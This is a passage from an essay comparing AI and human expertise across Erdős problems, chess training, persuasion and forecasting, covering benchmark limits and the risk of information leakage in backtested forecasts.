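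Epoch AI's set of open Erdős problems avoids that restriction. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left behind hundreds of questions that nobody has answered, so a system can't get full marks by matching what people already know. But claims about them need careful checking. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems, but the model had only found solutions that were already published. In January 2026 AI systems produced a new proof for one of the problems, and the mathematician Terence Tao judged that they had done so more or less by themselves.

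Solving an open problem isn't always a superhuman achievement. Some of Erdős's questions are famous, but others may have stayed open because no expert ever spent a week on them. The number of solved problems matters less than how hard people had tried to solve them. The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis would therefore count for far more, if it holds up, because mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis since 1859.

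### Clear rules and cheap practice

Evidence from games may not carry over to other fields, because games are unusually easy to practice. AlphaZero played about 44 million games of chess against itself during training. Similar practice is possible in mathematics but not in economic policy.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favor tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, and so miss the messiness of real work. He cites internal OpenAI data on the length of real research tasks that its systems can complete with 80% reliability. Between June and October 2026, that length grew much more slowly than benchmark-based forecasts had predicted. This is good evidence against assuming that success in games carries over to everything else. But slow progress in messy work doesn't show that people are near the limit there.

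Machines gain more from practice than fast calculation, contrary to what Narayanan and Kapoor's account of chess suggests. In 2024 DeepMind researchers trained a network on 10 million chess games that an engine had annotated. The network chose each move without looking further ahead, yet it reached a grandmaster's rating in online blitz against people. It had learned something closer to intuition from the engine's calculations. The training still required billions of examples from a superhuman engine, and no such source of examples exists for diplomacy or business.

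Persuasion has no exact rules, and the AI systems that beat the debaters were general-purpose models given written instructions. They had not practiced through millions of conversations with themselves. Machines can therefore beat experts outside games, although their lead in persuasion was much smaller than in chess and depended on speed.

Forecasting falls somewhere in between, because its questions have clear answers but those answers can take months to arrive. Developers avoid the wait by giving a bot only information from before some past event, asking for a forecast, and repeating the process with different instructions. People can't practice this way because they can't forget how the event turned out. The method can also overstate the bot's skill if later information leaks in, and according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus distrusts claims of superhuman forecasting that rest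 on past questions.

AI's progress in mathematics has also changed expectations for forecasting. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville thought that language models might be the wrong tool for his work, because they seemed poor at producing insights near the frontier of knowledge. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says that he changed his mind after they began to solve important open problems in mathematics, and that AI forecasters are now close to human performance. He works with a company that develops AI forecasters.

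AI has not yet been shown to match people on the hardest forecasting questions. Governments often want to know what would happen if they adopted a policy, and Alexander writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that experts think AI is still worse than the best superforecasters at such conditional questions. Institutions also need forecasts several years ahead, while the Metaculus Cup lasts four months. A forecaster at one AI company believes that people are still better at these longer forecasts, but capable AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to test this.
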